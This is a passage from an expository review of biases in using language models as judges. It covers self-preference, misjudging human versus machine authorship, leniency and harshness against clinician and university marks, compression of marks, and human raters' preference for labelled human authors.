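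Current models differ in whether they favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer and three showed almost no preference. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the judges that favoured their own answers most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for the other answer.

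In medicine, however, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge favoured its own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Because the rankings are of the same answer, its quality cannot explain the gap, though the figure slightly exaggerates the effect because each judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. One possible reason for the stronger result is that medical answers rest on factual claims, and a model grading without references will tend to accept the same false claims it made when answering. Giving the judge checked reference material should reduce this kind of self-preference, but rewriting the answers in another style would not.

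### Recognising who wrote a text

GPT-4 could often recognise its own news summaries, but it did badly at telling people from machines in conversation. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, used 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, in which people questioned an unseen "witness" and decided whether it was a person or a machine. Half the witnesses were human. In the "inverted" test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the transcripts and made the same decision. The transcripts also went to 109 students.

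| Who decided | Correct | Took real people for human | Took the best GPT-4 witness for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questioners | 64.8% | – | 50.9% |
| Students reading transcripts | 48.6% | 58.2% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 36.4% | 34.8% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% | – | – |

Both models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so they misjudged what human conversation looks like. But they recognised ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, every time. GPT-4's small lead over GPT-3.5 was not statistically significant, so greater knowledge was little help.

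The GPT-4 witnesses had instructions for how to respond to their questioners, unlike a model that simply answers a question. The test also measured whether judges could identify the author, not how they rated quality. A judge may prefer machine text without knowing that a machine wrote it, or identify the author correctly and still grade fairly. Still, the result means that telling a judge to ignore whether an answer is human or artificial offers little protection, since the judge may be wrong about which is which.

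### Better answers or a biased judge?

*Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* (Széll, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) reported an overwhelming preference for AI answers. Three anaesthetists with 10 to 20 years' experience answered 34 questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered the same questions under the same length limits. GPT-5.2 then compared each model's answers with each anaesthetist's, using clinical guidelines as its reference.

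Without guidelines in the answering models' prompts, GPT-3.5 won 67.6% of its comparisons, GPT-4o won 79.4%, and GPT-5.2 won 95.1%. With guidelines, GPT-4o won 91.2% and GPT-5.2 97.1%. The judge preferred the model to every expert in every condition, although GPT-3.5's narrowest lead (21 of 34 questions) could be due to chance.

GPT-5.2 judged its own answers, so self-preference could have raised its win rate. Self-preference is a less natural explanation for GPT-3.5's wins, but a general preference for machine-written text could account for them. The judge also tended to choose the second answer and saw each pair in only one order. Because that order was random, this bias would mostly pull the win rates towards 50%, so it can't explain the models' lead.

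The AI answers may have been better in some ways. Two specialists reviewed the answers to five questions without knowing who had written them. They found the clinicians' answers concise but more likely to omit details from the guidelines, and the models' answers more complete but sometimes lacking nuance. The clinicians had no access to guidelines, but the judge treated them as the standard, so a short answer that a colleague would understand perfectly could lose. The most important missing check is that no independent experts judged the full set of pairs. If specialists who didn't know who wrote each answer also chose GPT-5.2's answers about 95% of the time, there would be little reason to suspect the judge.

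#### A test with known errors

Pairs with a known error, which can test a crowd's accuracy, can also reveal a judge's bias. In half the pairs the wrong answer should be the machine's, and in the other half the person's. The judge's tilt towards machine text is then:

tilt = (share of wrong machine answers chosen over correct human ones) − (share of wrong human answers chosen over correct machine ones)

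Suppose there are 50 pairs of each kind. A judge that chooses 20 wrong AI answers and 5 wrong human answers has a tilt of 40% − 10%, or 30 points. A judge that chooses 12 wrong AI answers and 13 wrong human answers makes just as many mistakes but has almost no tilt. If the AI answers still beat the human ones in the main study when the second judge scores them, bias is a much less likely explanation.

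The errors in the human and machine answers should be equally hard to spot. Machines may make subtler mistakes than people, and a judge that missed those would seem biased towards machines. A researcher can avoid this by starting with a correct human answer and a correct machine answer, then adding the same false claim to one of them at a time. This tests whether the judge weighs an error equally for both authors, but not whether it undervalues a human answer for being brief or informal. Testing that still requires experts who don't know whether a person or a machine wrote each answer.

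### Scores that are too high or too low

Like some of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested, newer judges can score answers too high or too low overall. One reason is that a rubric's wording leaves open how good an answer must be to earn a 4 rather than a 3. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, July 2026) compared five model judges with six clinicians. Both used 11 criteria and a scale from 1 to 5 to rate answers that models and other clinicians gave to questions from community health workers in Rwanda.

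The figures below are odds ratios. In the first column, a value above 1 means that the judge tended to give higher scores than the clinicians. In the second, it means that raters gave higher scores to longer answers, and in the third, to answers from their own group (the same model family for a judge, other people for the clinicians).

| Rater | Score level | Longer answers | Own group |
|---|---|---|---|
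| Clinicians | 1 | 1.20 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.81 | 3.38 | 1.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 2.57 | – |

GPT-5 was much harsher than the clinicians and Gemini was far more lenient. Claude came closest, but its result was too uncertain to meet the researchers' standard for equivalence, which no other judge met either. Claude matched the clinicians on 4 of the 11 individual criteria. Although its overall scores were similar to theirs, it rewarded length much more than they did. GPT-5 rewarded length no more than the clinicians did, so a strong preference for long answers, like the one Wu and Aji found in GPT-4, is not universal among newer judges.

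Measuring a judge's average error on a sample and subtracting it works only if the error is stable. Gemini was lenient on eight criteria but not all, and some judges' errors grew when they rated answers in Kinyarwanda instead of English. Combining judges helped a little, and the best combination matched the clinicians on five criteria, but it could not fix mistakes that the judges shared. For example, nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians found bias in some.

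The direction of the error also depends on the task. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 101 health messages that experts had already rated. The experts' median total was 16 out of 25, compared with 18 for Claude and Gemini and 19 for ChatGPT. Claude and Gemini never gave the lowest score on any item, while the experts gave it 11.7% of the time.

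The leniency, which Di Pumpo and colleagues call consistent, didn't hold for every criterion. Claude and Gemini rated the quality of the information more harshly than the experts did, and ChatGPT's ratings of information quality and persuasiveness did not differ significantly from the experts'. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences makes models agreeable and therefore generous. That may be part of the cause, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5 was so harsh in the Rwandan study. Models wrote all 101 messages in Di Pumpo and colleagues' study, so it can't show whether the judges would have been as generous to human writers.

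If a judge scores every answer too high or too low by the same amount, comparing the gap between the scores for human and AI answers removes that error. But leniency can still hide a difference if it pushes both answers to the top of the scale.

### Middling marks and surface features

Some judges give too many middling scores, which undervalues the best answers and overvalues the worst. *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026), from the Cambridge-led project OpRaise, found this in university essays when it compared official marks in psychology with marks from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. There were 761 essays, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. The table shows how the three models' combined marks compared with the official ones.

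| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The researchers suspect that agreement was highest at Cambridge because marks there varied least. Less variation would make it easier to assign the right class, but it can't easily explain the kappa, which usually falls when marks vary less. It may matter more that Cambridge's essays all came from supervised exams, while Manchester Metropolitan's were all coursework.

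On average, every model scored essays with an official mark of 75 several points too low and essays with an official mark of 50 several points too high. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes the same pattern in a separate test of ChatGPT on 50 bioscience essays.

Part of this pattern would appear even between two human markers. If their marks average 62, have the same spread and correlate at 0.6, essays that one marker gives 75 will get about 70 on average from the other (62 + 0.6 × 13), because some of the 75s were lucky. The gap at the top and bottom is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it looks, although universities moderate official marks, which should remove some of this luck.

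Better evidence comes from OpRaise's compression score, which compares the spread of the models' marks with that of the official ones. A score of 1 means the same spread, and the models' compression scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.82. In the example of the two human markers, a judge that captured only what both markers agreed on would have a spread of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6). A score of 0.82 may therefore not be a fault, but 0.47 suggests that the judge did avoid high and low marks.

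The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more words linking ideas. These effects were small, but these features had almost no relationship with the human marks. Even a small effect can matter when a judge compares an AI answer with a human one, because the AI answers may have more of these features on nearly every question.

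The researchers tried prompts with the full marking rubric and the expected distribution of marks, but even the best prompts did not remove the compression. Averaging the three models' marks did not remove it either, because all three were biased in the same direction. A researcher could stretch a judge's marks to match the human spread, but this would also magnify its mistakes. Pairwise comparison avoids compression because the judge does not assign marks. Surface features can still influence the judge, so a researcher should also report win rates for pairs of answers with similar length and vocabulary.

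### People's preference for human authors

Sometimes the disagreement comes from the people. In an experiment on disclosed authorship, GPT-4 and professional writers from a large consulting firm wrote short advertisements and campaign messages, which about 1,200 online participants rated. One group knew nothing about the authors, another knew that a person, GPT-4 or both together might have written each text, and a third knew exactly who had written it.

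Participants who knew nothing about who wrote the texts were more satisfied with GPT-4's than with the professionals'. Participants who knew that a professional had written a text rated it higher and said they would pay about 20% more for it, but knowing that GPT-4 had written a text made no significant difference. The participants therefore favoured people rather than disliking AI. Knowing only that professionals had written some of the texts did not raise the ratings of the professionals' work, so the effect came from labelling individual texts. Even with the labels, GPT-4's texts did at least as well as the human ones.

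A judge that doesn't know who wrote an answer can therefore disagree with people who do, even if it makes no mistake about the text. Panickssery and colleagues' test with swapped names suggests that authorship labels can influence models too.

Raters can still guess whether a person or an AI wrote an answer when the labels are removed. The clinicians in the Rwandan study gave clearly higher scores to answers by other clinicians. Williams and colleagues treat this as a bias. The clinicians may have recognised a familiar style, but the human answers may also have suited local conditions better. The odds ratio can't distinguish between these explanations because the study had no independent measure of quality. In Salinas and colleagues' blinded comparisons, contracts professors tended to favour the AI answers, so experts don't always prefer human ones.

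Raters can also guess wrongly about who wrote an answer. In the inverted Turing test study, students took the best GPT-4 witness for human more often than they took real people for human. If raters reward answers that seem human, hiding who wrote them could help the machine. Researchers can check for this by asking raters, after grading, who they think wrote each answer. If the raters' preferences follow their guesses rather than the true authors, the human scores contain a bias that researchers should not expect a judge to copy.
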